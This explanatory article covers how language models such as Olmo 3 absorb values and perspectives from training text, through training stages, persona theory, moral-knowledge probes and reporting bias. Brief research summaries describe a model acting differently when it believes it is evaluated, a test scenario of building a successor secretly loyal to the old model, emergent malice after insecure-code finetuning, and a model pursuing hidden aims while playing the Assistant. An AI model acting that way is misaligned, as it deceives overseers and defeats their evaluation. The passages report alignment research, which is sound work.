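# Values and perspectives that language models learn from their training text

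## What does it mean for a language model to learn values from text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a corpus, an enormous collection of writing that people mostly produced for other purposes. They then train it again to behave as a helpful assistant. The corpus contains many expressions of values, because people argue in it about taxes and abortion, praise and condemn one another, give advice, and report what other people want. A model that predicts such writing well can reproduce most of this on request, and it often gives an opinion when asked for one. People disagree about how much of that opinion comes from the corpus and whether "opinion" is the right word. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly how training works, and it easily becomes confused because "values"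 and "objective" each have several meanings.

### From raw text to an assistant

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, released the training text, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished model. Most developers release the finished model at most. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was made, from start to finish. The model comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

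Text enters a model as tokens, short strings that are often whole words and sometimes fragments or punctuation marks. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.9 trillion tokens and 3.48 trillion words in the corpus of OLMo 2, the institute's previous model, which splits text in the same way. So a token is on average a little shorter than a word.

In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text (up to 8,192 tokens for Olmo 3) and at every position assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Write x₁, …, x_T for the tokens and θ for the parameters. The training procedure adjusts θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as it can:

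L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Suppose a document contains the sentence "Childcare should be free for all parents", and after "all" the model gives "parents" a probability of 0.5. The loss at that position is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the probability had been 0.05, the loss would have been about 3.0, and training would have adjusted the parameters more strongly towards predicting "parents". The loss does not depend on whether the sentence is true or whether childcare should be free. A lower loss means the model better predicted what somebody wrote, though predicting people's writing well requires a fair amount of knowledge about people.

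The smaller Olmo 3 model makes one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens in this way. In midtraining, it then does the same prediction task on 100 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code, and questions with answers. The institute labels about 58 percent of this text as synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. Finally, the model trains on 50 billion tokens that include many long documents, which prepares it for inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as a web page might.

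Post-training turns the base model into one that reliably answers. For the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3, it has three steps. In supervised finetuning, the model continues to predict tokens, now in example conversations. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training reinforces those that score well, for instance because a program confirms that a calculation is right. Post-training uses much less data and time than the earlier stages. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists 3 gigabytes of example conversations against 4.05 terabytes of pretraining text. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages up to the base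 model took about 47 days, and post-training a version that reasons step by step took about nine more.

Ceron and colleagues also state that pretraining took 90 percent of Olmo 3's base-model computation and midtraining the other 10, but the token counts imply a more uneven split. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × tokens × parameters arithmetic operations. For the smaller model, that gives roughly 2.5 × 10²³ for pretraining and 4.2 × 10²¹ for midtraining, a ratio nearer 98 to 2. The 90 percent figure probably comes from OLMo 2, for which Walsh and colleagues report at least 90 percent for pretraining and 5 to 10 percent for midtraining. Some set-ups do come close to a 90 to 10 split, such as *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which gave its experimental models 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. Midtraining's small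 share of the computation need not mean a small effect, because it comes late, and Ettinger and colleagues cite findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

The training stages also overlap. About 6 percent of Olmo 3's midtraining text is instruction data, and roughly another 8 percent is worked-out reasoning, which the institute added to prepare the model for post-training. The base model therefore doesn't purely reflect what people put on the web.

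### What the corpus contains

The pretraining corpus of Olmo 3 breaks down as follows, by the count of Ettinger and colleagues.

| Kind of text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages with mathematics | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

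The label "web page" describes how a text reached the corpus but gives very little information about what kind of writing it is. A news report, a forum thread, a recipe and a sermon would all count in the top row, and there are no separate figures for them. The institute did sort its web pages by topic, using the 24 topic classes of *Organize the Web* (2025), a project that labels web pages by subject and format. The classes include politics, religion, literature, social life, and crime and law. The web pages certainly include news, since Ceron and colleagues could identify news outlets by their web addresses. A good deal of paid journalism is presumably missing, because the institute excluded paywalled content and sites that forbid collection, according to its own description, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

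The institute's first corpus, *Dolma* (2024), listed public-domain books and social media among its sources. Olmo 3 has no separate category for books, so it includes a book only if the text appears on a web page or among the PDFs. Forum posts and Wikipedia return in midtraining as source material for questions. Nearly 6 percent of the midtraining text consists of multiple-choice questions that a model generated from posts and comments on academically relevant Reddit forums, and 3 percent consists of comprehension questions on Wikipedia passages. The multiple-choice questions probably do not fully preserve the original posters' stances.

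Other open corpora have a similar makeup. Web data made up over 95 percent of OLMo 2's pretraining text and roughly 80 percent of the 450 billion tokens in *OPEN-1B* (2026), a smaller and more recent open model. Outsiders cannot check the proportions for models whose developers keep the corpus secret, but one such model, Qwen 3, which is comparable to Olmo 3, used about six times as many tokens.

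Only a small part of the training text takes a recognisable political side. Ceron and colleagues had two language models label a random sample of about 474,000 English documents from the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus, excluding code and mathematics. About 6 percent were labelled left- or right-leaning. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the models tended to label left-leaning texts as neutral. Politics is also only a small part of what people value. Advice on feeding toddlers would count as neutral here, even though it carries assumptions about what parents owe their children. The mixture of views in the corpus also depends on how its documents were selected, since its 3.15 billion web documents are what remained of 252.6 billion after filtering, classification and sampling.

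### Knowing, saying and acting

Take the question whether childcare should be free. A model can "have values" about it in at least three ways.

A language model may simply learn what people value, much as it learns facts about chemistry. Such a model can list the parties that favour free childcare, predict how a single parent and a childless pensioner would probably answer a question about it, and write a passable leaflet for or against it.

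Expressing an opinion when asked is something else, and harder to establish than it looks, because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question or from one try to the next. Ceron and colleagues therefore ask many times. They use 239 statements from voting advice applications, the websites that match voters to parties, in seven European countries. One of the statements proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. Each statement comes in six versions (the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of meaning), each version goes with 12 different instructions, and the model answers each combination 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of a model on a policy area is then

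Stance = (1/n) · Σⱼ aⱼ · rⱼ

where n is the number of statements that bear on the policy and that the model answered, aⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on whether agreement with statement j supports or opposes the policy, and rⱼ is the model's response on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement with the childcare statement counts in favour of an expanded welfare state. If r is a plain average, a model that agreed in 1,620 of the 2,160 cases and disagreed in the other 540 would get 0.5 on this statement. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model comes down on the same side nearly every time, and a score near 0 that it wavers. Ceron and colleagues call this "stance" and avoid "bias", since people tend to hear "bias" as a fault in need of repair.

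A language model can know about a subject without having a stance on it. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 80.3 out of 100 on SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and 75.0 on the social-science part of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. In the stance test, the same base model had no statistically significant stance in two of eight policy areas, and Pythia-12B, an older open model, had none in four. Some of these results reflect base models' difficulty following instructions, which can garble their answers, rather than neutrality. Law and order is better evidence because the post-trained versions of Olmo 3, which don't have this difficulty, also show only a very weak stance there. Even this evidence is not conclusive, because the score averages over statements, so firm answers in opposite directions could cancel out.

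Another reason to hesitate before crediting a base model with an opinion is that it is unclear whose opinion it would be. A model is likely to write in favour of free childcare when it continues what looks like a trade-union newsletter, but not when it continues what looks like a leaflet from a taxpayers' association. Researchers use the word "persona" for the kind of speaker whose words a model is predicting at a given moment. Tice and colleagues define what pretraining leaves behind as the range of behaviours a base model draws on when a prompt puts it in the role of a particular persona. On that view, the "opinion of the model" is shorthand for the opinion of whichever persona appears when the prompt names nobody, or names an AI assistant.

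Acting on a preference is a further step. If a town council had a model draft its budget, and its drafts kept shifting money towards nurseries though nobody had mentioned childcare, the model would be acting on a preference, whatever it said when asked. A model can also state a preference without acting on it, for example by endorsing free childcare in every interview but still drafting the budget exactly as instructed. Another might decline to give an opinion and yet slant each summary it writes.

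Tests of how a language model acts often use descriptions of actions instead of real ones. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, write 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question gives a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model being tested is asked to design its successor, and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or loyal to the old model's values while appearing faithful. They asked each question in eight formats, with the two options in both orders, and counted how often the model picked the worse action. They say this measures how the model predicts that an "AI assistant" persona will behave. The test falls somewhere between measuring opinion and measuring action, because the model's choice has no effect in the world.

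### Accurate, even-handed, independent

People who dislike a model's opinions often ask for an objective model instead. They may want it to be accurate about what free childcare costs, how many parents use it, and what happened to employment where governments introduced it. They may want it to be even-handed on questions that facts don't settle. Two people can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether childcare should be free, because they weigh taxes, parents' careers and time at home differently. An even-handed model would present both cases fairly. Or they may want it to be independent, so that its answers don't depend on who supplied the training text.

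A model can meet one of these demands and fail another. A corpus containing only true statements about the benefits of free childcare would be accurate but one-sided. A debate programme that gives equal time to the correct cost and an invented one is even-handed, but it misleads its audience. If a ministry writes both columns of a pro-and-con sheet, the sheet may look fair, but the ministry has still decided which objections the reader sees.

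Even factual and contested text are hard to tell apart in practice. Ceron and colleagues point out that a description of a country's tax system can pass as plain information, but that a very slight change, such as dwelling on the system's inefficiencies, makes it political. Two of their annotators read 200 documents from the Olmo 3 corpus and marked whether each supported or opposed various policies. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.89 for environmental protection, 0.62 for expanded social welfare (which includes childcare) and 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. Any measurement of a corpus's balance is therefore uncertain, because it depends on judging which texts take a side.

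Ceron and colleagues also argue that real political neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion equal room would mean including defences of Nazism and might violate constitutions or human rights. They ask developers to document what a corpus contains but do not call for a balanced one. Their argument rules out neutrality between all conceivable views, but it is much weaker against the modest demand that a model treat two mainstream parties fairly on an issue such as childcare. It also shows that somebody has to decide which positions deserve a hearing, and that this decision is a value judgement.

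No training text is fully independent, since every document has an author with reasons for writing it. A more usable measure of independence is how much a model's answers would change if its text came from different sources, for example if one government's press were removed from the corpus or if people who rarely post online had written half of it. Agreement between models from different teams is weak evidence of this kind of independence, because the teams may use the same sources. OLMo 2 and *OPEN-1B* come from separate projects, but both take web text from DCLM-Baseline, a ready-made collection of filtered pages, so any slant in those pages goes into both models' training data.

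## How does predicting text teach a model about human values?

The training loss is the negative log of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. This formula has no term for authors or values, but they matter because a model can predict text better if it infers who is probably writing and what that person believes.

### Guessing the author

Suppose a fraction q of the documents that begin a certain way go on to endorse free childcare, and the model gives endorsement a probability of p. If endorsement takes a single token, the average loss at that point is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. Training therefore pushes p towards q, which depends on who writes documents that begin this way.

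In a hypothetical corpus, type A authors write 70 percent of the documents and endorse free childcare 90 percent of the time, while type B authors write the other 30 percent and endorse it 20 percent of the time. With no clue about the author, the model should predict endorsement with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the document has already used the phrase "taxpayers' money", which is four times more likely in a type B document, the odds of A against B change from 0.7:0.3 to 0.7:1.2. The probability of type A drops to about 37 percent, and the predicted probability of endorsement drops to about 46 percent. More cues like this, if they are independent of one another, would lower it further.

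| Cues that point to type B | Probability that the author is type A | Best prediction for endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 69% |
| 1 | 37% | 46% |
| 2 | 13% | 29% |
| 3 | 4% | 22% |

In documents with one cue, a model that ignored the cue and stayed at 69 percent would have an average loss of 0.80 at this point, compared with 0.69 for a model that used it. The gain on this single token is modest, but the same guess about the author also helps the model predict later text, such as a sentence about property tax, the choice between "investment" and "handout", or the closing appeal to the reader.

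The same arithmetic applies when the model writes. Given an opening with no cue, it will endorse free childcare in 69 percent of its continuations. Once written, the endorsement becomes part of the context and serves as evidence about the author. The probability of type A rises to 91 percent, and the rest of the text will mostly read like type A. If the model writes a rejection instead, type B becomes more likely, at 77 percent. On a stance scale from −1 to 1, repeated questioning would give this model a score of 0.38, though type A authors average 0.8, type B authors average −0.6, and no author in the corpus has a score of 0.38. A base model holds many perspectives, and the context selects among them, sometimes strongly and sometimes hardly at all. A single score for its opinion therefore mostly reflects the mix of people who write texts with that kind of opening.

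None of this establishes what happens inside the model. It could lower its loss by learning that "taxpayers' money" tends to come before complaints about subsidies, without representing anything like an author. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) studied this with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of propositions, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had one author, the three types were equally common, and nothing in the text identified the author. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles, each containing ten propositions.

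Of the articles that this model then generated, 31 percent were consistent with a type A author, 33 percent with type B and 36 percent only with type O, close to the proportions in the encyclopedia. A linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the model produced type A text 89 percent of the time. So the model had formed something that works like a guess about the author, and this guess affected what it wrote.

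Real text gives similar results, at least for simple attributes. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. It predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy. When the experimenters fixed it at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly.

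A model predicting text can also guess at the author's aims. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, models from around 2022 answered roughly 38 percent of them truthfully, and larger models did worse than smaller ones, presumably because they were better at predicting popular misconceptions. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no information about the questions, so the models must have had many of the correct answers available and produced them more often when the supposed author cared about the truth.

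Andreas is cautious about how broadly this applies. The experiments cover only narrow aspects of an author's state of mind, all in English, and the models he describes often failed to stay consistent with earlier text. Given a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, one model added that she used to make it all the time. Some text also has no single author with a purpose, because a program generated it.

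### From authors to personas

A model has to predict the words of other people besides a text's author. A novel has characters, an interview has two speakers, and a forum thread may have dozens. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a model playing a part. In the simplest set-up, the developer puts a short description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's first message, and the model continues the script. To predict what such a character would say, the model draws on the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training text.

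Shanahan and colleagues qualify the comparison between a model and an actor, since an actor knows the part in advance and the model has not committed itself to one. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks it to reveal the object. The answer will fit all the earlier replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one (unless it wrote the object down somewhere). Similarly, several characters usually fit a conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. They conclude that a base model has no authentic voice of its own underneath the parts. A user who provokes it into making threats has found one of the many characters it can play, not a hidden agenda.

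*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more precisely, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona if their values stay the same, and their persona and situation together predict what they do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents the current form of this account, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate a large range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", which is the character users mostly interact with.

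Some of the evidence comes from unexpected side effects of further training. A model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests may begin to express a wish to harm people. A model trained to use archaic bird names may state that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues point out that, in both cases, a person who does the first thing is more likely to do the second. The model seems to treat its training examples as evidence about who is speaking, as in the childcare example. A variation on the code experiment supports this reading. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the model learns to produce the same code but does not become broadly malicious, since writing insecure code on request reveals little about the programmer's character.

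Measurements inside models suggest that these representations form early. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, and pushing the activity along it makes the model show more of that trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports such vectors for four traits within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining, which is about 13 billion tokens for a run as long as the smaller model's. The same directions still largely worked for steering the finished assistant. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed, with the preference-pair stage suppressing them most, but did not erase the directions. The experiment does not show which parts of the corpus produced them.

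Researchers, including proponents of this account, disagree about how complete it is. Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's research blog, describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims itself. At the other, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. They think their observations do little to settle which view is right. They also warn that current tools may detect representations inherited from pretraining more easily than those created by post-training, which would make the evidence for the account look stronger than it is. They expect that a large increase in post-training could add goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona.

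Context can select among perspectives in a post-trained model as well as in a base model, even though post-training is meant to make one persona the default. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five post-trained models choose between pairs of countries from a list of 15, on six questions such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models answered with no setting, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of these five conditions, making 300 comparisons in all. The choices differed significantly in 111 of them, where chance alone would give about 15. All five models leaned more towards countries of the Global South in the video script and more towards the Global North with no setting.

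A second experiment measured how many units of one outcome a model would trade for another, such as lives in two different regions. Changing the setting changed these rates by a median factor of 2.47, though the broad ranking of 50 outcomes held. Part of this change may come from the model doing the task well, since a person who asks for a Reddit post presumably wants it to read like one. However, Trhlik and colleagues did not tell the models to adopt a different identity, and only the video script had the model speak as the user. A model's answer to a question asked outside any writing task is therefore weak evidence about the values in the text it will write for practical tasks.

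### Learning from descriptions

The cues discussed so far appear in the text that the model is continuing, but a model can also use statements from its training text that appear nowhere in the current prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context learning. Marks and colleagues describe two examples. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training text contained no examples of German replies, but the model answered in German when the experimenters later told it to respond as Pangolin. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints (labels for the kind of data that a piece of code handles) only when somebody is evaluating it. The model then added them when the prompt stated or implied an evaluation.

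Prediction explains fairly well how facts a model learns about a character can shape the model's behaviour. The model can use such a fact to predict the character's next line, and for a language model, predicting the line and producing it are the same operation. If the next line belongs to a character called Pangolin, for example, the model can use what it has learned about Pangolin to write it.

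This means that a corpus can influence a model's conduct without containing examples of that conduct. A model might learn how judges treat bribes from court transcripts, but also from a textbook sentence saying that judges must refuse gifts. The evidence is limited, because both experiments repeated one invented fact many times in training, and the model had no competing information about Pangolin. Neither experiment shows what a few passing remarks would do among trillions of tokens. Tice and colleagues studied something closer to that situation when they varied the amount of pretraining text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems.

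### Testing for moral knowledge

If guessing authors teaches a model what people care about, researchers should be able to find that knowledge before anyone trains the model on moral questions. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tests this using the "utilitarianism" part of ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). This part contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, and the task is to say which scenario in each pair is more pleasant. One pair compares eating an apple that turned out to be sour with eating a sour laundry capsule. Formally, the model has to supply a function U that assigns each scenario a number, with U(s₁) > U(s₂) whenever people find s₁ more pleasant than s₂.

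Freire and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, an embedding model that turns a passage into a list of 1,536 numbers. They gave it the scenarios with no further instructions and computed the first principal component, the single direction along which the resulting lists differ most. They scored each scenario by its position along that direction. They used the human labels only afterwards, to determine which end of the direction is the pleasant one and to set a threshold. This method picked the more pleasant scenario 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6 percent after training on the whole labelled training set.

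The result is informative because it uses a single direction. A classifier given all 1,536 numbers could have learned what "pleasant" means from the labels, but a classifier given one number can learn almost nothing from them, so whatever distinguishes the apple from the laundry capsule was already in the embedding.

The result has weaknesses, some of which Freire and colleagues raise themselves. Scenarios that people wrote to compare pleasantness will differ most in pleasantness, so the choice of data partly explains the result. The 73.9 percent comes from one of the best combinations of model and prompt, and in one model family the larger versions did worse on this measure. BERT-large is also a weak baseline. With 300 components the best accuracy rose to 81.8 percent, and in 2023 Rodionov and colleagues got about 88 percent from GPT-4 by prompting alone.

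The subject matter is also narrow. The crowdworkers who wrote and ranked the scenarios took the point of view of a typical person from the United States, and other workers threw out sets with substantial disagreement. A high score shows knowledge of what most Americans find pleasant in cases that hardly anyone disputes. It shows little about a model's knowledge of promises, fairness or loyalty, or of how people elsewhere would judge the scenarios.

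Newer evidence on emotion supports the view that such knowledge comes from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers detect emotional content from the internal states of base models as accurately as from those of instruction-tuned versions. Post-training rearranged the representations but did not create them. It is hard to see how a model could know what one owes to a distressed person without something like the ability to recognise distress, though the two are not the same.

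### Does it matter that a model knows?

In 2023 these abilities led to an argument about whether earlier fears about AI had been mistaken. Many of those fears came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger had written for years about the danger of giving a powerful machine the wrong goal. In one of Yudkowsky's fables, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish-granting device throws her out of it. He hadn't specified that he wanted her alive and unhurt, and a complete list of such conditions would be very long.

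Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had made part of this problem much easier. He separates the task of writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the task of getting a machine to pursue what that function recommends. GPT-4, then the leading model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant by an instruction, even when the literal wording allowed something else. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the reply. Barnett thinks this came close to solving the first task, and that MIRI had presented that task as hard. He quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

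Barnett warns at the top of the post that he is not claiming MIRI expected machines to be ignorant of human values. He also does not argue there that GPT-4 cares about anything.

MIRI's side replied that the second task had always been the hard one. Yudkowsky answered that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality accurately, and he distinguished what a system can predict from what it prefers. Soares recalled people saying that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was making it care. On this view, the device in the fable could be excellent at conversation and the man would still have to get the right content into its goals. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language this well so early.

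The historical dispute depends on how one reads old essays, and Barnett makes a reasonable case that MIRI's writers treated both tasks as difficult. A more useful question is whether GPT-4 came close to completing the first task, which depends on what the function is for. If it has to judge everyday cases as well as a person would, the tests support Barnett, and models have improved since. If a powerful system will search for whatever outcome scores highest, everyday accuracy is not enough, because the search will favour outcomes that the function overrates, including strange ones that no test question covered. The two sides also don't always mean the same thing by "human values". Barnett means the judgements people give when asked. Yudkowsky has also written about what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, a higher standard that Barnett regards as an aspiration rather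 than the minimum for avoiding disaster.

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that gives more direct evidence about caring than any test of moral knowledge does. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. A similar preference appeared across 50 versions of the message with different tasks. The base model from which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the two results about equal probability in most versions, as expected for a fair coin.

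The base model could presumably tell which task was vile, but this didn't affect its prediction, so at least here, knowing human values did not amount to having a preference. Post-training produced something that works like a preference, and it showed even in text that the Assistant was not meant to write. This supports MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring. It also gives some support to Barnett's optimism, because ordinary training methods moved the model from knowing towards caring. But this is a single experiment on one company's model, and a preference about coin flips doesn't show what a much more capable system would do with real power.

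In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality, or even lie about its motives. He finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises as a decent person's would, though he adds that this doesn't show that smarter systems will be easy to align. On the persona account, the disagreement depends on whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. If it is, finding out what the Assistant cares about is enough to show what the system's goals are. But if the underlying model has goals of its own, its good answers to moral questions are evidence about a character it can play, and they would look much the same whatever those goals were.

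## What about human life and values can text not tell a model?

A model can only learn from what somebody wrote down, and people don't write down a random sample of their lives. Some of the resulting gaps can be measured, and larger models have already narrowed them. If certain arguments are right, other gaps will remain however much text a model reads.

### What goes without saying

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, using counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times. "Was late" occurred 15 times as often as "was on time". For transport accidents, they could compare the text with official statistics.

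| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The last column is rough, because the text also covers other years and countries, but a plane crash clearly gets thousands of times more attention than a car crash. Computers that learn from such records can draw badly wrong conclusions. Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period.

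Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for the bias. People try to be as informative as necessary and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, so they leave out what their readers already know. They also write about what interests people. A report on a forest fire mentions destroyed homes and dead residents, even when neither is surprising, but rarely mentions chipmunks. This second distortion is partly useful to a model learning about values. The model could correctly conclude from the crash counts that people find plane crashes especially dreadful, though not that flying is more dangerous than driving.

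Ordinary decency is harder to learn from text. Hardly anyone writes that they returned a borrowed pen or that a meeting passed without shouting, so quarrels and crimes take up a far larger share of the corpus than of most people's lives. But writers also reveal what they take for granted when they report exceptions. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" and "I hadn't slept in days". Social rules can be inferred in the same way, since "he didn't even apologise" implies that he owed an apology. A model that does more than count words could learn a good deal from such sentences.

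Colour is a convenient test of how well language models learn facts that writers tend to leave out, because the right answers are easy to get. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with a huge collection of digitised books. Writers named a colour in about 6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in about 20 percent for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. "Green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Picking the colour mentioned most often in the books gave the right answer for only 43.9 percent of the single-colour objects, and the best text-only model they tested got 42.9 percent. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal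 Models*, extended the tests to shape, material and size, and concluded that larger models did no better.

But the models in both studies were small, mostly with a few hundred million parameters. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) gave the colour test to much larger ones. With five worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM got 53.0 percent of the single-colour objects right at 8 billion parameters, 73.2 percent at 62 billion and 80.8 percent at 540 billion. As PaLM grew, its answers matched human judgements more closely and the word counts slightly less closely. One would expect the reverse if larger models simply memorised more word pairs. Over all 521 objects, the largest PaLM scored 64.9 percent with the examples and 42.6 percent without them, so it had evidently learned information that it didn't use until the prompt made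 the task clear.

Liu and colleagues note that large models may have memorised longer passages that state the colours outright, or learned that "most bananas" calls for a different answer from "a banana". A model could also match objects to colour words without having learned, for instance, that scarlet is a kind of red, they add. But on any of these explanations, the text contained the information and the smaller models failed to extract it.

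Colour is an easy case, because a banana's typical colour doesn't depend on who buys it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested knowledge of events by checking which sentence in each of 1,215 pairs a model rated as more probable. The models almost always rated "The teacher bought the laptop" above "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible but one was unusual, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. Their ratings also carried over poorly to rewordings with the same meaning. Most questions about how people treat each other resemble the nanny example. Leaving a friend's wedding early is possible, for instance, and a model needs information about how unusual and how rude that is.

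More recently, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) treats this problem as solved for text, and credits large collections of common-sense statements that supply what ordinary writing omits. PaLM's results suggest that size helped too. The paper itself is about models that learn from captioned images. Caption writers also leave out the obvious, and the paper argues that scale can't fix that. It cites a 2024 finding by Ye and colleagues that people from different cultures describe different features of the same picture under identical instructions. If the same is true of how people describe conduct, a model may have trouble distinguishing local assumptions from universal ones, particularly when the people who would find those assumptions strange wrote little of its training text.

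### What people profess and what they do

Economists distinguish the preferences that people state from those that their choices reveal, and text contains far more of the first. A company may praise family life on its website while its managers hold meetings at six in the evening. Both are evidence of the company's values, but only the website is likely to end up in a training corpus. Conventions also make much writing one-sided. Eulogies leave out the dead person's debts, people praise unwanted presents in thank-you notes, and candidates write election leaflets to win votes.

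Most races have more losers than winners, but Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" 66,011 times in text and "lost the race" only 10,430 times. Neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" appeared 22,512 times. They mention the stigma of losing as a reason, but newspapers also have good reasons to write about winners, so the counts don't measure vanity alone.

People's choices, such as what they buy and how many hours they work, can also be a misleading guide to their values, as their writing can. Someone who keeps failing to give up smoking may not want to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Hardly anyone would say that the digits changed what the goods were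 worth to those people. They also cite evidence that people describe their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a broader objection to inferring values from choices: people have limited capacity to think decisions through, some of their values have no common scale, and they construct some preferences while choosing.

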